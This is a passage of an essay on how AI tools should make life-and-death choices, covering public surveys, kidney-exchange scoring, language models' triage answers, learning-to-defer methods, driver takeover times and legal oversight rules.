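The Moral Machine was a website where visitors chose whom a driverless car should kill when it could not stop. The scenes varied the age, social status and species of the potential victims, and whether they were obeying the law. The site collected 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries, according to *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026). Awad and colleagues published the results in *Nature* in 2018. The strongest preferences were for sparing people over animals, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old.

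The forty million decisions came from volunteers, many of them young men, and a self-selected sample does not become representative just because it is large. The scenes also stated exactly who would die, which a real car never knows. In 2019 Dewitt, Fischhoff and Sahlin published a reply in *Nature* titled "'Moral machine' experiment is no basis for policymaking".

A more specific problem is that visitors had to choose a side. The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported in 2020 that when people could ask for the car to treat both sides equally, most did so for features such as age and sex. Someone who would rather ignore age but has to pick between a child and a pensioner will probably save the child, and the website recorded that choice as a preference for the young.

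The Moral Machine team also ran a more traditional study, published in 2020, with 70,000 people in 42 countries. In every country, people found it most acceptable to turn a trolley onto a side track, less acceptable to turn it onto Thomson's looped track, where a man's body stops it, and least acceptable to push a man off a bridge into its path. The share of people who accepted each act varied widely between countries. A designer can therefore expect broad support for treating these cases differently, but cannot apply an exact threshold from one country in another.

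People also answer differently as citizens and as buyers. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015; published in *Science* in 2016) surveyed people about cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save a larger number of pedestrians. Participants approved of such cars and wanted other people to have them, but were less keen to buy one themselves, especially when they imagined their family on board. They also disapproved of laws requiring such cars, and said they would be less likely to buy a driverless car under such a law.

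An invented town shows why this is a dilemma. Every resident owns a car and also walks. Each car has a one in a million chance per year of having to kill either its only passenger or two pedestrians. The table gives one resident's yearly risk of dying this way, in deaths per million.

| The resident's own car | All other cars protect their passengers | All other cars minimise deaths |
|---|---|---|
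| Protects its passenger | 2 | 0 |
| Minimises deaths | 3 | 1 |

If every car minimises deaths, each resident's risk of dying is one in a million, compared with two in a million if every car protects its passenger. But whatever the others do, a buyer can lower their own risk by one in a million by choosing the protective car, so if everyone reasons like this, they all end up with the higher risk. A law could prevent that, but Bonnefon and colleagues worried that it would put people off driverless cars altogether, which would lead to more deaths if those cars are safer than human drivers.

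The conflict may be milder than it sounds. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021), which discusses the same surveys, points out that people who imagined riding alone slightly preferred the harm-minimising car, and that most cars carry only one person. The questions were also about buying a car. A robotaxi company sets one policy for its whole fleet, so its passengers can refuse the ride but cannot choose a more protective car. The citizens' answer is therefore more useful for a fleet, provided the company tells passengers its policy.

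### Survey weights in a kidney exchange

In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. Software searches for the swaps because there are too many combinations for a person to check. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) tested a way to use public opinion to choose between equally good sets of swaps.

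The researchers began by asking 100 people, recruited online, which patient features a kidney policy should consider and which it should ignore. Age came up most often, with 80 mentions in favour and 10 against, although the researchers say its count was probably raised because they had given it as an example. Habits that affect health had 53 mentions in favour and 5 against, and general health had 44 in favour and 9 against. The researchers kept these three features and dropped the rest, including having dependents (18 in favour, 5 against).

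Next, 289 other people compared eight invented patients in all 28 possible pairs and chose who should get a single kidney. The researchers turned the answers into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank sports teams:

$$P(i \text{ is chosen over } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

Here $p_i$ is the score of patient $i$, and the top patient's score is set at 1.

| Age | Alcohol before diagnosis | Other health | Score |
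|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | one drink a month | healthy | 1.000 |
| 30 | one drink a month | skin cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | five drinks a day | healthy | 0.103 |
| 70 | one drink a month | healthy | 0.070 |
| 30 | five drinks a day | skin cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | one drink a month | skin cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | five drinks a day | healthy | 0.011 |
| 70 | five drinks a day | skin cancer in remission | 0.003 |

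The software then runs twice. On the first run it ignores the scores and finds $Q$, the largest number of patients who can get a kidney. On the second, it looks for the set of patients $M$ with the highest total score among the sets that are just as large:

$$\max_{M} \sum_{i \in M} p_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad |M| \ge Q$$

If one set of swaps would treat three patients and another two, the three always take priority, whoever they are. The scores only break ties, for example when one pair could swap with either of two others and somebody has to be left out. This is lexical priority, with numbers first and personal features second. Freedman and colleagues had a good reason for this order, since nobody in the survey had compared two patients with three, so the scores contain no information about that choice.

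They simulated five years of matching, 20 times with the scores and 20 times without. About 62% of pairs found a match either way. Without the scores, all eight kinds of patient were matched equally often, but with them the software matched the top kind nearly twice as often as the bottom kind. Almost all of the difference was among pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. So scores that officially only break ties did much to determine whether these patients got a kidney, as Jølstad and Gustavsson's criticism of tie-breakers would lead us to expect.

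The scores also hide disagreement. The formula predicts that about 60% of people would choose the healthy 30-year-old heavy drinker over the healthy 70-year-old who rarely drinks. The software would favour the younger patient in every such tie, so the view of the other 40% would never affect the outcome.

Another difficulty is that a score reflects how often people prefer a patient, not how much more they think that patient's treatment matters. Suppose one set of swaps treats the top and bottom patients in the table, and another treats two patients of the second-ranked kind. The first set is chosen because its scores total 1.003, against 0.472 for the second. Freedman and colleagues also tried evenly spaced scores from 1 down to 0.993, which keep the same ranking but favour the second set, by 1.998 to 1.993. In their simulations the two scoring methods gave nearly the same results overall,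 so such reversals must be uncommon or cancel out. They call the method a proof of concept and advise against using these scores in a real exchange.

### Clinicians and people who explain their choices

Only some of the questions about which patients should get priority are medical. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) mentions an earlier study in which kidney specialists gave priority to health factors and preferred to leave social ones to policymakers, and another in which ethicists, health professionals and the general public favoured different policies for allocating organs. Freedman and colleagues add that medical training does not obviously help anyone judge how much it should matter that a patient has small children. A hospital should therefore ask its doctors how long patients are likely to live and what difference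 in survival is too small to matter, but it needs other people's views on the rest.

Surveys record what people choose but rarely why. In 2024 Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public, who explained their reasoning as they chose between patients for a transplant. The patients differed in expected years of life gained, dependents, obesity, working hours after the transplant, time on the waiting list and serious crimes.

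Most models of such choices are linear: they multiply each feature by a fixed weight and add up the results, so a second child counts for as much as the first. Half of the people interviewed did not weigh features this way. One considered whether a patient had dependents but not how many. Others cared about waiting time mainly once it reached five to ten years, the time they had heard patients usually survive on dialysis. Two counted children only if the children, or the patient, were young. A decision tree, a chain of if-then questions, can represent such thresholds, but it would need a great many branches, and different ones for each person.

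Several people reasoned much as the bounded rule does. One first compared the years each patient would gain and considered dependents only if the years were close. Others ignored small differences in waiting time. Three suggested that features that might be unfair should have little or no weight, or should only break ties. The rule is easier to explain to the public because some people already reason this way, but that doesn't make it right.

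Four of the 20 changed their minds during the interview, and six were unsure of their decisions. One said working hours shouldn't matter, but then used them as a sign of how well the patient would feel after the transplant. The interviewers had taken two of their three comparisons from a study in which many people gave different answers on different occasions.

If a person changes their answer because they have thought of a new reason, the second answer is probably better, and a designer should use it. If the answers drift from day to day, neither deserves more trust, and the designer should treat the two patients as close to tied. The designer cannot tell which has happened by asking once and offering only two buttons. Twenty interviews are enough to show that people reason in these ways, but not to show how common each way is.

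### Asking language models

A language model can answer thousands of such questions in an hour, and some hospitals already use language models to help with diagnosis and paperwork. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared people with nine language models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3, three versions of Gemini and two of DeepSeek.

One test reused Freedman's eight patients and the 289 people's answers. All the models matched people on the top two and bottom two patients, but many gave more weight to drinking than to age, while people did the opposite. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, regardless of other differences. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker. These models behaved as if they ranked features strictly, with no margin.

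The models' answers were also far more uniform. Across 14 questions, about 17% of people's answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% of answers from each model. When the researchers added a coin-flip option, people used it regularly but the models hardly ever did. Rewording this option as "both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models.

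Dickerson and colleagues then trained four smaller models on 30 answers from each of 132 people and tested them on ten more answers from each person. Training raised the accuracy of the best model, Qwen 3 14B, from 58% to 77%, and from 45% to 66% when the coin was a third option. The models also began to choose the coin, but more than 60% of their coin flips came where the person had picked a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped. A decision tree trained on the same answers scored 78% without the coin and 64% with it. A hospital that wants to copy local opinion could therefore use the tree, which is about as accurate as the best model and which anyone can read.

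*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, August 2026) reports a very different result for twelve newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. In its cases, two patients need the same kidney and have the same prospects, but one used to smoke, drink heavily or take drugs. The models could choose either patient or decide at random. The figures for people come from an earlier study.

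| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Patient is responsible for the habit (1 to 5) | 4.42 | 4.43 |
| Deciding by the habit would be unfair (1 to 7) | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| Gave the kidney to the patient without the habit | 67.6% | 9.4% with step-by-step reasoning, 24.7% without |

Overall, the models decided at random in 82.6% of trials. They assigned the patient as much blame for the habit as people did, but this did not affect who got the kidney.

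Hosseini and colleagues attribute the difference from the earlier study to the cases. Dickerson's patients differed in age, health or family, which gave the models a basis for choosing, while Hosseini's patients differed only in blame. Renaming the random option "flip a coin" did not change the result, so the wording does not explain it. But only Llama 3.3 was tested in both studies, so changes in how companies train their models may also have contributed.

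Under the bounded rule, these two patients are tied and blame is a secondary consideration. Most of the models settled the tie by lot, which is defensible, but their agreement adds little support for that choice. Companies train their models on overlapping text and in similar ways, so the twelve models are far from independent. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) found similar uniformity in decisions about rare diseases, where every model it tested put justice first. But in the kidney study, Llama 4 Scout almost always chose the patient without the habit, and GPT-5.4 mini chose the one with it about a fifth of the time, so a hospital that changed its software supplier could change how it breaks ties without noticing.

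A model is not always wrong to differ from people. Models without step-by-step reasoning chose the patient without the habit in 37% of trials when the patient with the habit had known the risks, but in only 13% when that patient had no way of knowing them. People's answers hardly changed. Many philosophers would side with the models here. Kauppinen, for example, holds people liable for a danger only if they could have foreseen it. Closer agreement with people can also be a bad sign. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* reports that larger models better match people's answers in the Moral Machine experiment, but those answers include preferences about age and social status that it may be wrong for a car to act on.

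### Triage systems with adjustable values

Some developers leave the choice of values to the user. *ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) describes software that prompts a language model to make triage decisions with a high or low level of one attribute. The six attributes are fairness, utilitarianism, risk aversion, sticking to protocol, continuing the care of a patient already in treatment, and moral desert (giving people what they deserve). The software changes only the instructions, so switching attributes requires no new training.

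In one example, a car has hit a thief and a person who was trying to stop him, and the thief's injuries are worse. Mistral 7B, a small open model, treated the thief first because of his injuries. When moral desert was set to high, it treated the other person first, on the grounds that they had more "moral merit".

The bounded rule would not allow that. Merit could count only in a tie, if at all, and these two patients are not tied if the thief would benefit more from being treated first. The example also shows that a medic who would never write "treat criminals last" into a policy could produce the same result just by changing this setting.

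The settings are also unreliable. Ravichandran and colleagues tested Mistral 7B, two Llama models and Qwen 2.5 32B. Without a setting, the models chose the option that matched the target about half the time, as would a model that chose the same way whether the target was high or low. With the setting, the averages rose to between 66% and 75%. The larger version of Kaleido, a model built specifically to weigh values, reached 83%.

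Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DecisionFlow*, corrected the 62 test cases behind these figures and expanded the set to 200. When GPT-4o answered directly, it scored 88% in the high settings and 22% in the low ones. If the two settings call for opposite answers, it still gave the "high" answer 78% of the time when asked for the low one. Their method has the model list the options and relevant facts, weight each fact, drop those with little weight and add up the rest. This raised GPT-4o's score in the low settings to 68% without reducing its score in the high ones.

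People who checked the method's intermediate steps found that it extracted information well, but that scoring and applying constraints needed the most improvement. The bounded rule depends most on those two steps. Ordinary code should therefore apply the constraints, for instance by removing a patient's criminal record before the model sees the case. Users could still adjust settings such as risk aversion, within limits the hospital has approved.

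### When most people would discriminate

The main objection to all of these sources is that discrimination is unacceptable however many people prefer it. If most of a town disliked an ethnic minority, a survey could show a clear preference for treating its members last. A hospital that followed the survey would still wrong those patients, so constraints against discrimination must hold even when a majority opposes them.

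Freedman and colleagues partly answer this objection by leaving out features that people consider irrelevant, such as race. They admit that subtler bias could remain, because a permitted feature can stand in for a forbidden one. Their filter also relies on a vote, so it will not remove a bias that the majority does not see. Criminal records had nine mentions in favour and four against, so a simple majority would have let them in. The researchers excluded them only because few people had brought them up. Some of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed wanted to count serious crimes, while others objected that criminal records reflect existing bias in society.

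Constraints should come first, from law and public argument, and surveys should inform only the choices that remain. German law already forbids a car to weigh people by personal characteristics, so no poll about age could change what the car does there. People wrote the constraints too and may have been wrong, but courts and parliaments have to give reasons, and people who lose can challenge them. Freedman's respondents, by contrast, spent an average of seven minutes on the whole survey, or about 15 seconds on each choice between two lives.

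If designers ignore the public, their own preferences will settle the questions that the constraints leave open. The people who will live with the rule should be heard on those questions. In the car case, one such question is whether to put pedestrians or passengers first when the estimates do not show whether the lane or the barrier is better. The survey should include the option of treating both sides equally, and respondents should choose one rule for all cars, knowing that they will sometimes ride and sometimes walk.

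In the bed case, a hospital could ask the public how many years of expected gain it is worth giving up to save someone who would otherwise certainly die soon. Given the totals for A, B and C, any answer between about 3 and 20 years puts B first. If nearly all the answers fall in that range, the hospital has public support for breaking the tie between A and B in B's favour, even though people disagree about the figure. If half of the answers are below 3 years, people don't agree on whether B should come first, and the hospital should not use the survey to choose.

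## Deciding when the system should hand the choice to a person

If a survey does not settle whether A or B should get the bed, the hospital can still ask a doctor. This helps only if the doctor is likely to choose better than the tool, and by enough to make up for the delay.

### The deferral test

The loss from a choice is how much worse it turns out than the best available option would have. A tool should defer if its own expected loss is greater than the person's expected loss plus the cost of the delay:

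$$L_{\text{tool}} > L_{\text{person}} + C_{\text{delay}}$$

Suppose patients would lose 0.8 years of life on average if a triage tool chose and 0.5 if a doctor chose (all the figures in this example are invented). Each minute spent waiting for the doctor adds 0.02 years to the loss. If the doctor answers in ten minutes, the total loss is 0.7 years, so the tool should hand over the choice. If the answer takes twenty minutes, the total is 0.9 years, so the tool should decide. The two options are equal at fifteen minutes.

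The delay depends on how busy the doctor is. If each case takes ten minutes and two arrive together, the second waits twenty, so the hospital should defer one and let the tool decide the other. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for language models that can pass questions to a limited number of experts. In its model, the harm from deferring includes the extra waiting that each new case causes for later ones. Under the figures above, five cases waiting for one doctor would lose 3 years in total, and ten would lose 11. Doctors therefore have the least time to help during a surge, when many dilemmas arrive at once.

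Uncertainty about which patient would gain more is also a weaker reason to defer than it seems. A's expected gain is one year more than B's, and the standard deviation of the difference is 1.41 years. If the tool gives the bed to A, its expected loss is:

$$\sigma\,\phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sigma}\right) - d\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right) \approx 0.20 \text{ years}$$

Here $d$ is A's lead, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the difference, and $\phi$ is the height of the normal curve. Even a doctor who always knew which patient would gain more could save only 0.2 years, and a ten-minute wait would lose just as much. If the tool tossed a coin instead, it would lose 0.7 years on average, so asking this doctor would be worth the wait. The test should therefore measure the benefit of asking against the choice the tool would actually make without an answer.

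It may still be worth asking a real doctor about matters the estimates leave out, such as how much urgency should count. But a ten-minute wait for the answer may matter little to A, whose short-term risk of death is 0.10, and a great deal to B, whose risk is 0.45.

### Learning when to defer

A hospital rarely knows its tool's expected loss on a particular patient, let alone its doctors'. Learning-to-defer methods estimate both from past cases. Older methods let a model decline to answer at a fixed penalty, so it passed on the cases it was least sure about. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced the fixed penalty with the loss that the person would cause on the same case. Training then minimises the total of this quantity over all cases:

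$$(1-s)\,\ell_{\text{tool}} + s\,(\ell_{\text{person}} + \gamma)$$

Here $s$ is 1 if the tool defers and 0 if it decides, $\ell$ is the loss from the tool's or the person's answer, and $\gamma$ is an added penalty for using the person's time. In one of their examples, a model is often wrong about melanomas that have no pigment, but the doctor is wrong even more often. A model with only a fixed penalty for deferring would pass these cases to the doctor, while their model would decide them itself. Similarly, if a doctor is biased against a group of patients, a less biased model should defer fewer of that group's cases. In their partly simulated tests, deferring improved accuracy or fairness even when the decision-makers were biased or inconsistent.

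Later methods keep the same structure. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) describes how to use samples of an expert's decisions to train a classifier, which answers, together with a "rejector", which decides whether to pass the case to the expert. In *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024), the penalty for deferring can combine the expert's error with a fixed penalty for consulting the expert.

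All of these methods need cases with a known right answer. A biopsy can show whether the model or the doctor was right about a melanoma. But if B gets the bed, nobody finds out how long A would have lived with it, and nothing that happens later can show whether B's urgency should have outweighed a year of A's life. The methods can therefore learn whether the model or the doctor predicts survival better, but not which of them should decide how much urgency counts.

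Feedback can also be one-sided. In the setting that Saketos and colleagues studied, an expert checks only the answers that the model defers. If a model is right 70% of the time when it reports high confidence, and an expert checks three such answers, there is a 34% chance that all three are right. A system that took this perfect record at face value would stop deferring such answers, so it would never collect the evidence that its accuracy was lower. To avoid this, Saketos and colleagues use the lowest accuracy reasonably compatible with the record, which makes the system defer more at the start. They also assume that the experts are always right, an assumption that no hospital can make.

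Deferral can make people less accurate. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, trained three deferral methods on chest X-rays, of which only about 3% showed the rarer condition. When the methods deferred a tenth of all cases, these included between 38% and 48% of the rare ones. The researchers then asked 226 people to sort 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. Those who saw mostly one kind made more mistakes on that kind than people who saw a balanced mix, probably because they expected more variety and began to doubt correct answers. This result undermines the usual assumption that a person's error rate stays the same whatever the system defers, although sorting galaxies is very different from triage. A hospital should measure its doctors' accuracy on the mix of cases the system will send them.

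The test also leaves out accountability. Someone has to be able to explain the decision to the patient's family and answer for it, and a tool can do neither. Patients may also feel they have a claim to a decision by a person who can listen to them, even if that person is slightly less accurate. If a hospital valued this claim at 0.1 years, the total for a twenty-minute wait would fall from 0.9 to 0.8, the same as for the tool. However, the patient who wants a human decision and the patient harmed by the delay may be different people, so a hospital should limit how long anyone else has to wait because of that decision.

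### Four ways to divide the work

Deferral is one of several ways to combine a tool with a person. These ways differ most in what happens when the person is busy or asleep.

| Design | Who chooses | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | A doctor, after seeing the tool's recommendation | The bed stays empty |
| Divided cases | The tool in some cases, a doctor in the rest | The doctor's cases wait |
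| Prior instructions | The tool, using rules that people set beforehand | The tool's choice goes ahead |
| Human veto | The tool, unless a doctor stops it in time | The tool's choice goes ahead |

Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025), at the Dutch research organisation TNO, compared all of these except the veto. They ran the experiment in February 2021, when many people in the Netherlands feared that hospitals would soon have to turn patients away. The 21 participants, who had no medical background, played a doctor in a computer simulation. In each round, they sent 16 patients to intensive care, to a ward or home, with only three intensive-care beds and six ward beds. Everyone did the first round alone and then tried the three designs in random order.

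When participants and the tool divided the patients between them, the tool passed patients with similar scores back to the participants, which resembles deferring to a person in a tie. It also alerted the participant when the bed it recommended was unavailable.

An experienced ambulance nurse judged which decisions followed the ethical guidelines. Only 54% did, partly because there were too few beds to follow the guidelines for everyone. Decisions followed the guidelines most often when participants divided the patients with the tool, and next most often when participants only received advice. The tool working alone did not do significantly better than people working alone. The most simulated patients also survived when participants had advice or shared the patients with the tool.

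These results reflect this particular tool more than autonomy in general. The tool used a simple score that included the participant's own views on whether age, sex, marital status and profession should matter. A patient with a basic score of 2 and average fitness would normally get a ward bed. A single disfavoured trait, such as being unmarried, could lower the score to 1.8, and the tool would then send the patient home even if a bed was free. The nurse also judged each patient separately, without knowing how many beds were left, so participants could lose marks for keeping a bed free for a sicker patient.

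Participants reported a lower moral load, meaning the strain of making choices they would be reluctant to make in real life, when the tool acted alone than in any other round. A hospital might welcome this, since triage is hard on the people who do it, but it may also mean that participants felt less responsible for what happened to the patients. Van den Bosch and colleagues mention another study in which medical experts tended to distance themselves from a tool's decisions despite being told to stay critical. Participants also liked the task less in this round, and several said they felt less involved. The abstract reports that people exercised more control in the other two designs, but participants' own ratings of control did not differ significantly. With 21 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

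The veto's weakness is that silence can mean either the doctor agrees or nobody looked. A hospital that chooses this design should record whether the doctor opened the case. It should also expect the system to become fully autonomous during a surge, when doctors have no time to check.

For a tool like the one in the bed case, dividing the cases between the tool and the doctor seems the best starting point. It saves the doctor's time for decisions a doctor can improve, and the experiment gives it modest support.

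### Why a car cannot ask in time

A car facing a dilemma cannot divide the cases in this way because it has too little time. In the earlier example, a car travelling at 14 m/s first detected two pedestrians 10 metres ahead. Even under full braking, it would reach them in 0.93 seconds.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) defines takeover time as the interval between an automated car's request that the driver take over and the driver's first conscious input. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds, though the averages for different conditions ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds. Drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they had done it before in the same experiment, and when the request came as a sound or vibration. They were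 slower if they had been holding a device or looking at something else. Individual times varied more in conditions with longer averages.

After touching the brake, the driver still has to understand who is in danger and which paths are open. According to *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026), earlier research found that takeover time alone does not show whether a takeover is safe, because safety also depends on how well the driver understands the situation.

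Experiments therefore give drivers much more warning than a dilemma allows. In *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025), the car asked the driver to take over 4, 8 or 12 seconds before it stopped driving. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), a simulated car travelling at 100 km/h asked 7 seconds before it would have reached a collision ahead. It was then 194 metres away, more than three times the distance it would need to stop on a dry road.

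This points to a more basic problem with asking the driver. A car with warning time $\tau$ before it reaches a stationary obstacle can stop in time if

$$\tau > \frac{v}{2a}$$

With the same tyres as before, this is 1 second at 50 km/h and 2 seconds at 100 km/h, plus the software's reaction time. An average driver needs about 2.7 seconds to begin responding. So at any ordinary speed on a dry road, a car that sees the obstacle early enough to consult its driver can usually brake and avoid the dilemma. Ice is an exception, because the car may slide for five seconds or more, but a driver who takes over on ice can do little that the car could not. A truck close behind can also make braking dangerous, but it doesn't give the driver any more time to think.

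Takeover requests are still useful when there is time, such as when the car is approaching roadworks it cannot handle. Under the United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping, the driver normally has at least ten seconds to respond before the car starts slowing to a stop. But a robotaxi may have nobody in the driver's seat to take over.

People must therefore control what a car does in a dilemma by deciding it beforehand. Van den Bosch and colleagues make the same point about any system that has to act too fast for supervision, or without a network connection. For the car, this means that a named group at the company chooses between the lane and the barrier within limits set by a regulator, writes down why, and approves the software that carries out the choice. If the road or the evidence changes, the same group has to decide again.

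### Triggers, people and default actions

A hospital tool needs a short list of situations in which it must ask someone. The table gives one possible version.

| Trigger | Example | Who decides | Default action if nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tie that no stated tie-breaker settles | A and B, if the hospital has not decided how much urgency counts | The triage officer | Give the bed to the more urgent of the two, B |
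| Constraints that conflict | One rule forbids taking a patient off a ventilator, and another forbids using a ventilator where it no longer helps | Two doctors who are not treating the patient | Leave the patient on the ventilator |
| An unfamiliar case | A patient's disease does not appear in the survival model's records | A specialist on call | Treat the patient as tied with the leading patients |
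| An irreversible act | Moving a patient out of intensive care to free a bed | The senior doctor responsible for the ward | Do not move the patient, and ask again |

Ties need the most care because they can be common. With four broad categories and ten patients, the chance of a tie at the top was 81%. If every tie went to a doctor, the doctor would soon be approving recommendations without reading them. Hospitals should therefore state a tie-breaker in advance when they can.

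The tool also needs a way to recognise unfamiliar cases. A survival model can produce a narrow error margin even for a patient who resembles nobody in its records, so the margin is not a reliable sign that a case is familiar. A simple check is to count the earlier patients who had the same disease and a similar condition, and to refer the choice to a person if the count is below a fixed number. The default in the table prevents a patient with a rare disease from losing the bed just because the hospital has no data.

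Irreversibility is harder to define, because in a real dilemma every choice may lead to a death. If the tool waited for permission before every irreversible outcome, it would wait every time while the patients got worse. The trigger should apply only to acts that remove an option that waiting would keep open. Taking someone off a ventilator is such an act. Giving B an empty bed is less so, because another bed may open for A tomorrow.

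The tool should ask one named person, with a named deputy, because a message to a whole department lets everyone assume that somebody else will answer. The hospital can use the deferral test to set the time limit. With the invented figures, the limit is fifteen minutes after the request, including any time spent trying the deputy. If neither has answered by then, the tool takes the default action and notifies them both.

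A default has to suit the situation. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The driverless car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. Pulling over is a reasonable default after most collisions, since a stopped car may cause another crash. But after hitting a person, a car should stay where it is until someone has checked where that person is. The Cruise car had no time to consult anyone in the second before the impact, but once it had stopped, it could have waited for someone to check.

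### Whether a machine may decide whom to harm

The deferral test is based on the assumption that people are sometimes more accurate than machines. But many people want a human to decide however accurate the machine is, because they object to autonomised harming, in which a machine decides whether to harm someone and whom to harm.

One argument starts from rights. A reckless driver who hits a pedestrian wrongs her, because he had a duty not to hit her. If a driverless car's software compares her with somebody else and steers towards her, she also seems to have suffered more than bad luck. Yet the car has no duties, so, like lightning, it seems unable to wrong her.

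Another argument, made by the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser in 2015, is that a machine cannot make moral decisions for the right reasons, even if it makes the same decisions as a good person. It follows rules without understanding why a death matters, and it has no wish to get the decision right. A country is unlikely to appoint a judge who doesn't care about justice, even if all his sentences are correct. On this view, people owe it to each other to leave such decisions to someone who understands what is at stake.

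Defenders of the bounded rule can answer that people make the decision when they write the rule. If a car hits the barrier because its maker chose that tie-breaker, the injured passenger can complain that particular people treated her unfairly. This answer is good for a fixed rule whose results the designers can predict. It is much weaker for a neural network that has learned its own way of weighing lives, or for a language model whose answers its owners cannot predict. The objection is therefore a strong reason to keep the constraints and tie-breakers explicit.

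Meaningful human control is a proposed standard for the control people must keep over autonomous systems. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, explains its two conditions, which come from the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven. "Tracking" requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant facts and human reasons. "Tracing" requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to understand what it can do and accept responsibility for it. Neither condition requires someone to approve every action. A car that always brakes in its lane can meet the tracing condition if its designers understood and approved that policy. But it tracks reasons poorly if it would do the same whether there were one pedestrian ahead or ten.

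The objection is weakest when the machine would save many more people. If driverless cars halved the number of deaths, keeping human drivers so that someone could be blamed would mean accepting twice as many deaths. The objection is stronger in a hospital, where a doctor has time to decide and may be about as accurate as the machine. This is also a reason to divide the cases, with a person deciding those that depend on values.

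### When people do worse

A human decision is better only if the person actually makes it and does so reasonably well. Doctors in a surge are tired, and they may share the prejudices that the constraints are meant to exclude. They may also follow the machine because of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and overlook evidence against it.

In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category in about 80% of cases when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to about 46%.

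Automation bias can make deferral pointless. Suppose the doctor in the first example copies the tool's choice in a fraction $q$ of cases, with the tool's expected loss of 0.8 years, and otherwise decides independently with a loss of 0.5. Deferring with a ten-minute wait is then better than letting the tool choose only if

$$0.8q + 0.5(1-q) + 0.2 < 0.8$$

$q$ must therefore be below one third. A doctor who copies the tool half the time makes the result worse, because the delay harms patients more than the doctor's independent judgement helps them.

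Hiding the recommendation would stop the doctor from copying it, but would also leave the doctor without help on the hardest cases. Pesenti and colleagues describe earlier studies that raised both problems. It would be better for the doctor to rank the patients and record a reason before seeing the tool's ranking. If the two rankings differ, the doctor can reconsider. This takes longer, so the hospital has to include the extra minutes when it estimates the harm from delay.

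A system should not include a person as a formality if that person cannot realistically change the outcome. Longo lists what effective oversight requires, including the power to intervene, access to the relevant information and enough self-control to use them. Without these, the nearest doctor or operator takes the blame for a failure that began elsewhere. The researcher Madeleine Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A remote worker would be in this position if a robotaxi company made them responsible for what its cars do within a second.

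### Oversight in law and in developers' own rules

The European Union's AI Act classes emergency patient triage systems as high-risk, as Longo notes, and requires human oversight of them. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its output. Hospitals that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. The Act does not require a person to make every decision, so dividing cases between the system and people can be lawful if the oversight is effective.

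These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including emergency triage. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, the date is 2 August 2028. Software that ranks patients may also count as a medical device, so a hospital should check which date applies to its tool. Cars mostly fall outside these provisions because the EU regulates them through its vehicle approval rules.

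Companies that develop general AI models have published rules on weighing harms. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic lists a few actions that a model must never take, whatever the benefit. These limit the options before any weighing begins, as constraints do in the bounded rule. For other decisions, the model should consider how likely and how severe a harm is, how many people it would affect and whether anyone could reverse it. Anthropic also advises particular caution before destructive actions, because that is when pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. OpenAI's Model Spec contains similar guidance for models that act on a user's behalf, especially about side effects that are hard to reverse.

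Neither company wrote these rules for cars or intensive care, and Anthropic's assumption that a model can always obey every absolute restriction by refusing to act does not hold there. A car already heading for two pedestrians cannot refuse, and a hospital that leaves its only bed empty harms whoever would have used it. Designers who borrow such rules for these settings therefore have to add a default action and justify the harm it may cause.

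## Testing the rule and answering for its results

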